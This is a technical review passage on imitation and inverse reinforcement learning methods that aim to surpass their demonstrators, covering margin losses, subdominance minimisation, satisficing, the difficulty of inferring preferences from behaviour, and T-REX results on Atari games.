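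The new learner's average beat the demonstrator's on all four tasks, and its performance varied less between starting states. The ranges within one standard deviation of each average overlap on all four tasks. This means the demonstrator does as well as the learner from some starting states, not that the difference in averages is luck. With 1,000 starts, the learner's lead is more than 25 standard errors on CartPole and on the first version of MountainCar, but only about 3 on BipedalWalker.

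These standard errors describe the policies that Tao and Cao tested, not what another training run would produce. Tao and Cao list a stable final policy among their aims, but they report neither repeated training runs nor how performance changed during training. Their figures are therefore evidence of stable performance across starting states, but they provide little evidence about training stability.

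### Other methods beat the demonstrator too

Tao and Cao also compared their learner with earlier methods, using the total true reward. MountainCar gives −1 for every step, so scores closer to zero are better there. These are the averages:

| Method | CartPole | MountainCar | MountainCar, continuous | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New learner | 1,000 | −143 | 84 | 298 |
| Maximum margin | 983 | −153 | 81 | 274 |
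| Maximum entropy | – | −123 | – | – |
| Behavioural cloning | 886 | Failed | 72 | 287 |
| GAIL | 36 | – | – | 255 |
| Trained on the true reward | 972 | −162 | 82 | 290 |
| Demonstrator | 798 | −247 | 76 | 288 |

The maximum margin learner beat the demonstrator on three of the four tasks. On CartPole it beat the demonstrator by 185 steps, compared with 202 for the new learner, and on MountainCar by 94, compared with 104. So on those two tasks, the method that Tao and Cao criticise for holding learners back achieved about nine-tenths of their own method's improvement. It fell short of the demonstrator only on BipedalWalker, where it scored 24 points below the new learner.

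Maximum entropy performed best on MountainCar, the only task where Tao and Cao could get it to work. It trained for 30,000 episodes, while the new method had at most 5,000, so the result shows what maximum entropy can achieve with more training, not that it learns faster.

Some of the numbers differ between the two tables, and Tao and Cao do not explain why. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so the demonstrator's average steps and average reward should be equal, but one is 716 and the other 798. On MountainCar, the new learner tied with the learner trained on the true reward at 135 steps, but in the comparison of methods it led, with 143 steps to 162. These differences between measurements of the same methods are larger than the new learner's lead over maximum margin on either task.

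GAIL's score of 36 on CartPole is suspiciously low, even with a limit of 200 steps instead of 1,000. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated 10,000 simple, untrained networks with random weights for the 200-step version, and more than 3% of them averaged over 195 steps. Since GAIL did much worse than these on such an easy task, it was probably badly set up, and we can learn little from the comparison with it.

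### How good were the demonstrators?

A weak demonstrator is easier to surpass. On MountainCar, the demonstrator was a policy trained on the true reward, and it took 253 steps on average. When Tao and Cao used ordinary reinforcement learning to train their own actor-critic learner on the same reward, it took 135 steps, a little over half as many.

Based on public leaderboards, Oller and colleagues count MountainCar as solved at a score of −110 and the continuous version at 90. The demonstrators scored −247 and 76, respectively. The new learner did better, scoring −143 and 84, but reached neither threshold.

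On CartPole, even behavioural cloning beat the demonstrator, with 886 steps against 798. A perfect copy would have tied, so imprecise copying was apparently enough to improve on this controller. The averaging effect discussed earlier for GAIL may partly explain this, though the demonstrator here is a fixed rule rather than a randomised policy.

BipedalWalker has the strongest demonstrator relative to the other methods. The demonstrator scored 288, compared with 290 for the learner trained on the true reward, and the new learner beat the demonstrator by only 10 points. Most of that gain could come from fewer bad runs, since the spread fell from 69 to 27. The maximum margin learner had a reported spread of 1 on this task, but a lower average. This pattern fits a learner that improves a lot on weak demonstrators and slightly on strong ones, which any reasonable method might do.

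### Rewards for staying upright

Another reason CartPole is a poor test of reward inference is that its true reward is 1 for every step, so any constant positive reward leads to the best policy. Tao and Cao found that their inferred reward was nearly flat and close to the true one. A learner could infer such a reward while learning almost nothing about how the demonstrator balances the pole.

GAIL's always-positive reward has a similar weakness, since it favours longer runs whatever the demonstrations contain. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) call this a survival bonus and point out that it makes a good score hard to attribute to the learned reward. An always-negative reward instead encourages the learner to end the run early.

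The loss that Tao and Cao use tends to create a survival bonus on CartPole, meaning a positive constant that the reward network adds at every step. Early in training, the demonstrator lasts longer than the learner, so both terms of the loss push this constant up. Later, when the learner balances the pole for the full 1,000 steps, the margin term pushes the constant down while the added term pushes it up. For a typical demonstration of 716 steps and the paper's settings, the added term is stronger at every update after the first. With a much shorter demonstration, the margin term could be stronger.

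*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for imitation methods, includes a pair designed to expose such biases. In both tasks, the learner can keep moving between two states or end the run early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a method that always prolongs its runs does well on the first and badly on the second. Nobody has reported the new loss's results on this pair, but CartPole and MountainCar are a rough substitute because longer runs are better in CartPole and worse in MountainCar.

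The new learner did well on both. On MountainCar, Tao and Cao found that the inferred reward was zero almost everywhere except near the top of the hill, and higher when the car was moving fast. A survival bonus can't explain that result. The most likely explanation is that demonstrations reach the top and an untrained learner's runs don't, so the margin term raises the reward there. The learner then reaches the top faster than the demonstrator because later rewards count for less. This is evidence that the method infers something useful, but the ordinary margin is the part of the loss responsible. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that reward functions that can be positive or negative can overcome both the survival bias and the early-ending bias. This may also have helped here if the network could output negative rewards.

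### The drone

The most striking result comes from a test on a real drone. Tao and Cao had it fly indoors to a target about 1.2 metres away and land on it. At each step, the drone could hover or move in one of six directions. The demonstrator was a proportional-integral controller, a standard rule that corrects the drone's position using the current and accumulated position error.

Training took 279 flights and 14 demonstrations. The schedule also reaches 14 Fibonacci numbers by flight 279, counting 0 and both 1s, which supports the reading that ρ shrinks once per reward update. By the last update ρ would have been 0.87.

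Over ten test flights, the learner's average landing point was 2 centimetres from the target, with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres according to Tao and Cao. The demonstrator's was 26 centimetres away, with a standard deviation of 18 centimetres. Wu and colleagues restate the result as the average distance from the target, which was 5.7 centimetres for the learner and 27 centimetres for the demonstrator, a reduction of about 80%.

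Tao and Cao report that the inferred reward rose gradually towards the target area, so the learner may have followed that rise beyond where the demonstrator usually landed. Averaging out the demonstrator's scatter would not produce this improvement, because a learner that copied the demonstrator's average landing point would also miss by 26 centimetres.

But the demonstrator was a controller that began its descent once the drone was anywhere over a circle of 25 centimetres' radius, which counted as an acceptable landing area. The comparison therefore measures precision that the controller wasn't designed to achieve. The operator also chose when to stop training, after seeing that the drone was flying well. As with Abbeel and Ng's driving policies, this choice used information that was not in the demonstrations. Ten flights of a single trained policy can't show how much of the gain would remain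 if the stopping point were fixed in advance.

### What the experiments leave untested

The only part of the method that Tao and Cao varied separately was the set of discount factors:

| Discount factors in Γ | CartPole steps | MountainCar steps | MountainCar steps, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 ± 0 | Failed | 384 ± 103 |
| 0.995 | 998 ± 38 | 146 ± 44 | 278 ± 71 |
| 0.9 and 0.995 | 1,000 ± 0 | 135 ± 22 | 273 ± 61 |
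| 0.9, 0.99 and 0.995 | 1,000 ± 0 | 135 ± 32 | 261 ± 70 |

Discounting explains the failure at 0.9. A reward at the top of the hill, 150 steps away, keeps 47% of its value at a discount factor of 0.995, but only about one part in seven million at 0.9. The fact that the demonstrator reached the top then has almost no effect on the reward step.

Tao and Cao conclude that using several discount factors is critical to exceeding the demonstrator, especially on tasks with distant goals. In their results, however, a sufficiently high discount factor matters a great deal, while averaging several seems to help only a little. With 0.995 alone, the learner beat the demonstrator by 107 steps on MountainCar, and adding 0.9 saved another 11. In the continuous version, the second factor saved 5 steps and the third 12 more. Without repeated training runs, even these small gains may be due to chance.

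Tao and Cao did not test the margin term in a similar way. They did not train the same learner without the added term, with ρ held constant, or with ρ below 1/2, which their own condition on λ requires. Their maximum margin baseline can't replace these tests, because they do not say whether it used the same discount factors, update schedule and policy training. A difference in any of these could explain its small deficit on most tasks.

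Wu and colleagues do not add the missing comparisons. They average the margin over the K demonstrations in each reward update and describe the drone equipment in more detail, but their results on the simulated tasks are identical to those of 2020. There seems to be no independent replication. More recent work pursues the same goal differently. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the learner a bonus for trying states and actions whose outcomes are uncertain, so that it explores beyond what the demonstrations cover.

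A fairly small experiment would show what the new loss contributes. It would train the same learner several times on each task with the margin alone, with the original's shrinking ρ, and with ρ fixed at 0.3, keeping the discount factors and schedule the same. If the analysis of the linear case carries over to neural networks, the margin alone should do almost as well as the original at first, since the added term has only 1% of the weight at the first update. The runs with ρ fixed at 0.3 would probably depend heavily on what the learner did before its first reward update.

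## Can the margin be reversed so that the learner must beat each demonstration?

Tao and Cao's loss still uses the ordinary margin, which favours rewards under which the demonstrator outscores the learner. Subdominance minimisation reverses this, requiring the learner to beat each demonstration by a margin on every feature. Ziebart, who also led the work on maximum entropy, introduced the method with three colleagues in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022).

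The method describes behaviour by costs, such as the time a delivery takes, so lower numbers are better. Ziebart and colleagues say one behaviour Pareto dominates another if its cost is no higher on any feature. A behaviour's superhuman percentile is the share of demonstrations it dominates. The name can overstate the learner's ability, since a learner could reach 100% by dominating a set of clumsy demonstrations.

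Dominance is useful because it settles the comparison without anyone knowing the true weights. Write fₖ for the total cost on feature k. If fₖ(learner) ≤ fₖ(demonstration) for every k, then multiplying each inequality by a weight wₖ ≥ 0 and adding them up gives

Σ wₖfₖ(learner) ≤ Σ wₖfₖ(demonstration)

The weights can even differ between demonstrations, for example because the demonstrator was in a hurry during one of them. Syed and Schapire also assume the signs of the weights are known, but their guarantee compares the learner only with the demonstrator's average.

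### Measuring the shortfall

The number of dominated demonstrations changes in jumps, which gives a training algorithm little to follow, and often no behaviour dominates them all. Ziebart and colleagues therefore minimise the subdominance, which measures how far the learner falls short of beating a demonstration by the required margin. On a single feature it is

[α(f(learner) − f(demonstration)) + β]₊

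where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. They fix β at 1, so the expression reaches zero once the learner's cost is 1/α below the demonstration's. The slope α sets how quickly the penalty grows as the learner falls short. The total for a demonstration is either the sum over features or the largest single term.

Let the delivery robot's costs be one minus its scores, and let α be 5, which makes the margin 0.2. The demonstrator's average cost is 0.5 on each feature.

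skilled, speed: [5(0.3 − 0.5) + 1]₊ = 0

skilled, care: [5(0.4 − 0.5) + 1]₊ = 0.5

cautious, speed: [5(0.8 − 0.5) + 1]₊ = 2.5

cautious, care: [5(0.2 − 0.5) + 1]₊ = 0

The summed subdominance is 0.5 for the skilled policy and 2.5 for the cautious one. The skilled policy dominates the demonstrator, and its subdominance is above zero only because its lead on care is half the required margin. An exact copy of the demonstrator would have a subdominance of 2, so this objective penalises copying. The cautious policy does worse than a copy because its lead on care cannot make up for its shortfall on speed.

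Taking the largest term makes the method similar to Syed and Schapire's game. With one demonstration and equal slopes, the same mixture of 6/7 skilled and 1/7 cautious is best. Its subdominance, calculated from its average costs, is 0.36, compared with 0.5 for the skilled policy alone.

Ziebart and colleagues also relate subdominance to ordinary imitation. Without the margin, the α-weighted sum of absolute differences between two behaviours equals the learner's total lead over the demonstration plus twice the subdominance. For the skilled policy this distance is 1.5, all of it lead. For the cautious policy it is 3, from a total lead of zero and a subdominance of 1.5. A method that minimises the distance would penalise the skilled policy for being better, while subdominance counts only the shortfalls.

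### Why poor demonstrations drop out

Suppose the demonstrator's average comes from three deliveries: a poor one that scores 0.3 on both features, a middling one that scores 0.5 and a good one that scores 0.7. With α still at 5, the summed subdominances are as follows.

| Policy | Against the poor delivery | Against the middling one | Against the good one | Average | Deliveries dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
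| Skilled | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Cautious | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 0 of 3 |
| Stand still | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 0 of 3 |

The skilled policy beats the poor delivery by more than the margin on both features, so that delivery adds nothing to the policy's total. The total would not change if the robot had instead dropped the parcel and scored zero. A learner that matches average features would then have to lower its own from 0.5 to 0.4, because the average would fall by that much.

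Only the demonstrations that the learner has not beaten by the full margin still matter. Ziebart and colleagues call them support vectors, after the points that determine the boundary in a support vector machine. Better demonstrations are harder to beat, so they tend to be the support vectors.

A demonstration stops being a support vector only if the learner can beat it on every feature. Suppose battery use is a third cost and one recording shows the robot standing still. The robot delivers nothing in that recording, but it uses no power, so no working robot can dominate the demonstration. The recording would remain a support vector on battery use however bad it is for the owner.

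### The four steps

The original algorithm keeps a weight wₖ and a slope αₖ for each feature, and repeats four steps:

1. It finds the behaviour with the lowest total cost under the current weights.
2. For each feature, it picks out the demonstrations that this behaviour does not beat by the full margin.
3. For each of these support vectors, it raises the feature's slope if the learner beats the demonstration on that feature and lowers it if the demonstration beats the learner. A penalty keeps the slopes from growing without limit.
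4. For each support vector on a feature, it also multiplies the feature's weight by a number slightly above 1, which is larger for steeper slopes.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a weight of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on care, which makes the cautious policy optimal. All three deliveries are then support vectors on speed, but only the good one is a support vector on care. The fourth step therefore raises the weight on speed three times for each time it raises the weight on care. Once speed has more than 2/7 of the total weight, the first step returns the skilled policy.

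Ziebart and colleagues chose to learn the slopes. As a side effect, the slope that minimises subdominance is zero on any feature where the learner does worse than the average demonstration, and the penalty is then 1 per demonstration no matter how badly the learner does on that feature. With slopes of 0 on speed and 10 on care, the cautious policy's average subdominance in the table falls from 2.7 to 1.0. The skilled policy's average is also 1.0 at its best slopes, so the summed version gives the same score to a policy that dominates two deliveries and one that dominates none. The penalty on large slopes breaks the tie in favour of the skilled policy. Using the largest term instead of the sum also favours the skilled policy, with an average of 0.67 against 1 for the cautious one.

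### What the theory guarantees

Ziebart and colleagues prove that, on average, the learner dominates at least this share of new demonstrations:

1 − (number of support vectors)/(number of demonstrations)

If 15 of 100 demonstrations are support vectors, the bound is 85%. The proof works by leaving out one demonstration and retraining. If that demonstration was not a support vector, the learned behaviour stays the same and still dominates it, so only support vectors can cause failures. The corresponding guarantee for the summed version covers each feature separately.

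The bound assumes that the new demonstrations come from the same population as the old ones. It also requires that training end at the same behaviour if a demonstration with no influence is removed. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) makes this condition explicit by requiring the set of achievable cost combinations to be convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. A robot that can use only three fixed policies does not meet this requirement.

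A second bound uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the subdominance over N training demonstrations. If μ is below 1, the share is at least

1 − 1/N − ((N² − 1)/N²) × σ²/(1 − μ)²

With 100 demonstrations, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this also gives about 85%. The bound does not apply to the skilled policy in the table, where μ is exactly 1. Both bounds are informative only when the learner already comfortably beats most of its training demonstrations.

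Fisher consistency, which maximum margin planning lacks, here means that with unlimited data the learner would find the behaviour that dominates the largest share of demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the method has this property in an idealised version that can also stretch or compress each cost scale in any way that preserves its order. Stretching can push every dominated demonstration past the margin, where its penalty is 0, and compressing can bring the penalty for every other demonstration down to 1. If the penalty for a demonstration is its largest term, the average penalty equals the share of demonstrations that the learner fails to dominate. This does not hold with fixed cost scales, which is why the cautious policy could tie with the skilled one.

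### Moving a cursor

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on human demonstrations, whereas most earlier work on demonstrations of mixed quality used computer-generated ones. Twenty people each did 300 tasks in which they moved a computer cursor to a circular target at least 200 pixels away. The six cost features were the summed squares of position, speed and acceleration, each measured both along the line to the target and at right angles to it. The learner trained on 200 tasks and was tested on the other 100.

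The learner dominated 78% of the test demonstrations on all six features. For comparison, Ziebart and colleagues inferred a cost function with maximum entropy and computed the lowest-cost path under it, which dominated 50% of them. Maximum entropy assumes that bad demonstrations are exponentially rare, so a few very slow movements can change the inferred cost function a lot. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the maximum-entropy method's training data raised its result to only 72%.

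Cleaning the training data made the subdominance learner slightly worse, because it removed support vectors that resembled the test demonstrations. Maximum entropy did better once at least 70% of the training demonstrations had been removed. When Ziebart and colleagues cleaned the test data in the same way, the subdominance learner did better at every level of cleaning.

They also trained each method on one task at a time and compared the results with training on all 200. Measured by the costs learned from the full set, the subdominance learner's behaviour was 1.03% worse on average after single-task training, and maximum entropy's was 3.68% worse. This suggests that subdominance minimisation depends less on which demonstrations it receives.

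The 78% result is less demanding than the six features suggest. A cursor that moves straight to the target has no sideways movement, so it automatically beats everyone on three of the features. Low speed costs also tend to go with low acceleration costs, so the only real trade-off is between approaching the target quickly and keeping the speed down. The test also measured exactly what the subdominance learner, unlike the maximum entropy learner, was trained to achieve. None of the six features measures whether the cursor stopped inside the target.

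### Demonstrations that are merely acceptable

Shah and colleagues, including Ziebart, instead view the demonstrator as a satisficer. According to the economist Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, people facing a hard decision often settle for something good enough rather than look for the best. A beginner at a lunar landing game may be happy to land without crashing, even if the descent is slow and jerky.

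They formalise this as a set of aspirations. Each aspiration has cost weights, a threshold and a stretch of the run to which it applies. A run is acceptable if, for every aspiration, its cost on that stretch is below the threshold. The demonstrator's aspirations may change with skill, tiredness or the weather, and the learner never finds them out. But the demonstration was acceptable, so any run that dominates it must meet the same whole-run aspirations, provided the weights are not negative. Zero subdominance therefore guarantees an acceptable run without assuming that the demonstrator was nearly optimal.

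The original method infers cost weights and then finds the best behaviour for them. Shah and colleagues drop the inferred costs and train a neural-network policy on the subdominance directly. The learner runs its policy, adds up the costs and compares them with those of the demonstrations. It uses the negative of the subdominance as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Training starts from a policy that an offline version learned from the demonstrations alone, partly because a poor starting policy can drive all the slopes to zero.

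Another version compares short stretches of behaviour, so the learner can still learn the descent from a demonstration that descends perfectly and then crashes. It scored higher than the whole-run version on one of six tasks, lower on two and about the same on three.

Adding up costs can favor failure when runs can end early. In Shah and colleagues' example, every step costs 10 until the agent succeeds. A demonstration costs 40, a slower success costs 60, and a run that fails after three steps costs only 30, so the failed run dominates the demonstration. An always-negative reward produces the same bias toward ending early. They fix this by padding short runs with extra costs up to a fixed length, which works only if the designer knows that ending early is bad.

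### Scores on simulated robots

Shah and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from a deliberately suboptimal policy. They also collected 100 landings from inexperienced people playing the lunar landing game with an Xbox controller. The comparison methods included behavioural cloning, GAIL and T-REX, which learns a cost function from ranked demonstrations. T-REX here uses the same hand-made cost features as the subdominance learner. The table gives average true rewards over three training runs.

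| Task | Demonstrations, average | Demonstrations, best | Subdominance learner | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 116 | 194 | 198 | 70 | 200 | 199 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | 268 | 164 | 256 | 195 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,470 | 671 | 601 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,591 | 1,283 | 1,595 | 1,535 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 1,688 | 526 | 489 | 90 |
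| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 303 | 193 | −75 | −254 | −310 |

The subdominance learner's average score was higher than the demonstrations' average on all six tasks, and higher than the best demonstration's score on CartPole and HalfCheetah. No other method in the table beat the demonstrations' average on every task. But on three tasks GAIL, which used no hand-made features, came within 12 points of the subdominance learner or did slightly better. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, another comparison method, fell below the demonstrations' average on five tasks.

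The result on human players is the most interesting and the least certain. The learner leads by 20 points, but the demonstrations have a standard deviation of 118. Even if the average covers all 100 landings, its standard error is about 12. The four other versions of the method that Shah and colleagues tried scored between −487 and 6, all below the human players.

Shah and colleagues also varied the quality of the demonstrations by removing the best or worst 10% to 40%. As the demonstrations got worse, the subdominance learner generally held up better than T-REX, except on HalfCheetah.

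Their other measure is how often the learner dominates a demonstration, divided by how often one randomly chosen demonstration dominates another. A ratio of 1 means the learner dominates a demonstration only as often as another demonstration does. The ratio for the subdominance learner ranged from 1.03 on the lunar lander to 2.64 on CartPole, and it was above 1 on all five tasks with computer-generated demonstrations.

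On Hopper, this measure ranks the three methods in the reverse order of their true reward. GAIL had a ratio of 6.40 and a true reward of 601, the subdominance learner had 1.63 and 1,470, and T-REX had zero and 2,657. This suggests that the cost features described the task poorly. One possible reason is that a robot that falls early accumulates few costs of any kind, so a short, bad run can dominate a long, good one.

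### Outperforming fairness decisions

*Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) uses the same objective to train a classifier. Fairness between groups has several definitions that generally cannot all hold at once, and people disagree about how to weigh them against accuracy. Memarrast and colleagues avoid choosing weights by trying to beat existing decisions on every measure. The four measures are the overall error rate and three differences between two groups: in the rate of positive decisions, in error rates, and in how often positive and negative decisions are right.

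The experiments used census records to predict high incomes and criminal justice records to predict reoffending. For each dataset, an existing fairness method produced 50 sets of decisions as demonstrations, sometimes from data in which 20% of the labels and group memberships had been flipped at random. The learner beat 96% to 100% of these sets on all four measures.

The demonstrations were not always hard to beat. On the criminal justice data without added noise, two standard methods also beat all 50 sets, and each did better than the subdominance learner on three of the four measures. The superhuman percentile cannot rank these three methods because they all reached 100%. Memarrast and colleagues also warn that if the human decisions were made with bad intentions, a classifier could beat them on every measure and still not be fair enough.

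### Choosing the features

If the designer is unsure of a feature's sign and includes both the feature and its negative, the learner has no reason to improve on the demonstration in that feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game. With a fixed slope, the two penalties sum to 2 while the learner stays within the margin of the demonstration, and to more if it moves further away in either direction.

Missing features are a problem for both methods, but adding features to be safe makes dominance harder. If a learner has a 90% chance of beating a typical demonstration on each feature, independently of the others, it dominates 53% of demonstrations when there are 6 features and 12% when there are 20.

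Shah and colleagues try to avoid hand-made features by learning three cost features from demonstrations labelled as acceptable or not. This method gave their best score on Walker, 2,592, but scored −269 on the lunar lander, far below the demonstrator's score. It also requires someone to label the demonstrations.

### When no behaviour beats every demonstration

Each new demonstration can only shrink the set of behaviours that dominate all of them, and Ziebart and colleagues note in their conference slides that the set can become empty. This happens easily if the demonstrators want different things. Suppose one delivery scores 0.8 on speed and 0.4 on care, and another scores 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on care. A skilled policy that scores 0.7 on speed and 0.6 on care dominates neither, because it is slower than the first and less careful than the second.

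Training still selects a policy, because it only minimises the average subdominance. With α at 5, the average over these two deliveries is 1.75 for the skilled policy and 3 for the cautious one, so the learner chooses the skilled policy. This is a good choice for an owner who values speed and care equally, because the policy is worth 0.65 to them and the deliveries were worth 0.60 and 0.50. But its superhuman percentile is zero, so the guarantee about non-negative weights covers neither delivery. An owner who cared only about intact parcels would prefer the second demonstration.

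If each demonstrator is already optimal for some trade-off between objectives, the learner cannot dominate any of them. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) make that assumption in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* and try to recover the demonstrators' trade-offs. They point out that pooling conflicting demonstrations can produce a policy that is worse than necessary on every objective.

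*Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) keeps the aim of beating the demonstrator but lets the learner behave in several distinct ways. The method compares the full distributions of rewards that the learner and the demonstrator obtain, under a range of reward functions, and pairs the learner's runs with demonstrations. In the example above, a learner could score 0.85 on speed and 0.45 on care in half its deliveries, and 0.25 on speed and 0.85 on care in the other half. Each run would then beat the demonstration it is paired with, although no single run would beat both demonstrations.

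## What extra information lets a learner reach beyond its demonstrations?

Syed and Schapire's game and subdominance minimisation both depend on a designer who knows which features are good. Without one, the learner needs another way to tell which parts of the demonstrator's behaviour are mistakes. It could use a ranking of the demonstrations, a model of how the demonstrator goes wrong, or a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short.

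### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes the person's biases and limits. Formally, it maps a reward function to a policy, so p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the learner already knows π completely.

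Their first theorem has a one-line proof. Some planner returns the demonstrator's policy π whatever reward it receives, so every reward fits the behaviour. In the delivery example, the demonstrator might want fast, careful deliveries and be clumsy. It might want late, broken parcels and be bad at that, or it might want nothing and act from habit.

Watching an optimal demonstrator in many different environments can remove most of the usual ambiguity about rewards. It does not remove the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how the demonstrator plans, because a suitable planner can explain any new observation. Whatever policy the learner follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

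A natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three useless explanations come close to that minimum:

- The planner always follows π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
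- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

A learner that maximised the second reward would copy every mistake, and one that maximised the third would avoid everything the person does. Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't help to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program.

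Simplicity misleads the learner only if the sensible explanation is also more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and argue for this informally. A full account of someone's biases would need to state, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. The whole argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since anyone could design a language in which their favourite explanation is short.

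In practice, people infer one another's aims all the time and often agree. If a chess champion makes a poor move in a match for a large prize, nobody concludes that he wanted to lose, though they might if he were playing his own small child. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to agree like this, people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observing behaviour. They hope that, given a few of these assumptions, the rest could be inferred from data. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of them, which may make them easier to supply, but they would still be information that the demonstrations lack.

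### A model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument about learners meant to outperform people. Suppose a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, and must use the table to work out what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the learner imitate them perfectly. To improve on the person, the learner needs a model of their mistakes, which determines what to change and what to keep. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". We can't use predictive accuracy to identify the right error model, because all the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann consider predict exactly the same behaviour.

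Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games are also narrow tasks, so success at them does not resolve his doubt about broader ones.

One approach is to improve the demonstrations. In his Arbital essay on Abbeel and Ng, Christiano proposes that demonstrators use AI systems while they demonstrate. A learner that only imitated them could then far exceed unaided people, although it would not surpass its demonstrators. Another approach is to ask people for judgements as well as demonstrations, since they can often recognise a better performance than they can give.

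### Learning from a ranking

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, or "trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation". The demonstrations can all be poor, as long as someone can rank them approximately from worst to best. The learner then looks for a reward whose totals over the demonstrations follow that ranking.

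Let R̂(τ) be the sum of the inferred rewards along a demonstration τ. If τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the model gives that order the probability

P = exp(R̂(τⱼ)) / [exp(R̂(τᵢ)) + exp(R̂(τⱼ))]

and the loss is the sum of −log P over all the ranked pairs. If the better demonstration has a total of 2 and the worse one a total of 1, then P is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the totals raises the loss to 1.31. The all-zero reward gives every pair a probability of 50%, so any reward that orders the pairs correctly has a lower loss.

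Nothing in this loss compares the demonstrator with the learner. A reward under which the learner outscores every demonstration therefore incurs no penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner ranks three recordings. The best scores 0.8 on speed and 0.4 on care, the next scores 0.2 and 0.8, and in the worst the robot never moves. To the owner they are worth 0.60, 0.50 and 0. With weights a on speed and b on care, the ranking requires

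0.6a > 0.4b and 0.2a + 0.8b > 0

Together these force a to be positive and b to lie between −0.25a and 1.5a. Under all such weights, the skilled policy scores higher than both the cautious one and standing still. The learner therefore chooses the skilled policy, worth 0.65, and surpasses the best recording even though no one specified the sign of either feature. A learner that matched the recordings' average features would be worth only 0.37.

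This works because the two features vary differently across the recordings. If the owner had ranked three deliveries that scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on both features, the loss would depend only on a + b, so weights of (0, 1) would give the same loss as equal weights with the same sum. With weights of (0, 1), the learner would choose the cautious policy and gain nothing over the demonstrator's average.

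### Training T-REX on Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations for each. They took the demonstrations from a program at successive stages of learning the game and ranked them by true score. The inferred reward was a neural network that took screen images as input, with the score hidden.

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues trained the network on about 6,000 pairs of short clips for most games. They ranked the clips in each pair by the order of the full demonstrations they came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a bad game can contain a good stretch. To reduce the errors, they never started the clip from the better game earlier than the clip from the worse one. Otherwise the network might have been trained to rate the opening of a good game above the later stages of a bad one.

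T-REX then kept the reward fixed while the learner trained on it for 50 million frames, whereas the margin methods alternate between reward and policy steps.

For comparison, Brown and colleagues gave GAIL 10 demonstrations from the program's best stage, including the actions, which T-REX did not see.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
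| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These scores are averages over 30 episodes from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower. The demonstrations were also weak. In Pong, the learner surpassed them but still lost by two points on average.

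GAIL's scores are weak evidence about the limits of imitation. A successful imitator would score about as well as its demonstrator, but GAIL scored below the average demonstration in every game except Space Invaders. Its training evidently failed, even though Brown and colleagues had tuned its settings using expert demonstrations of Breakout and Pong.

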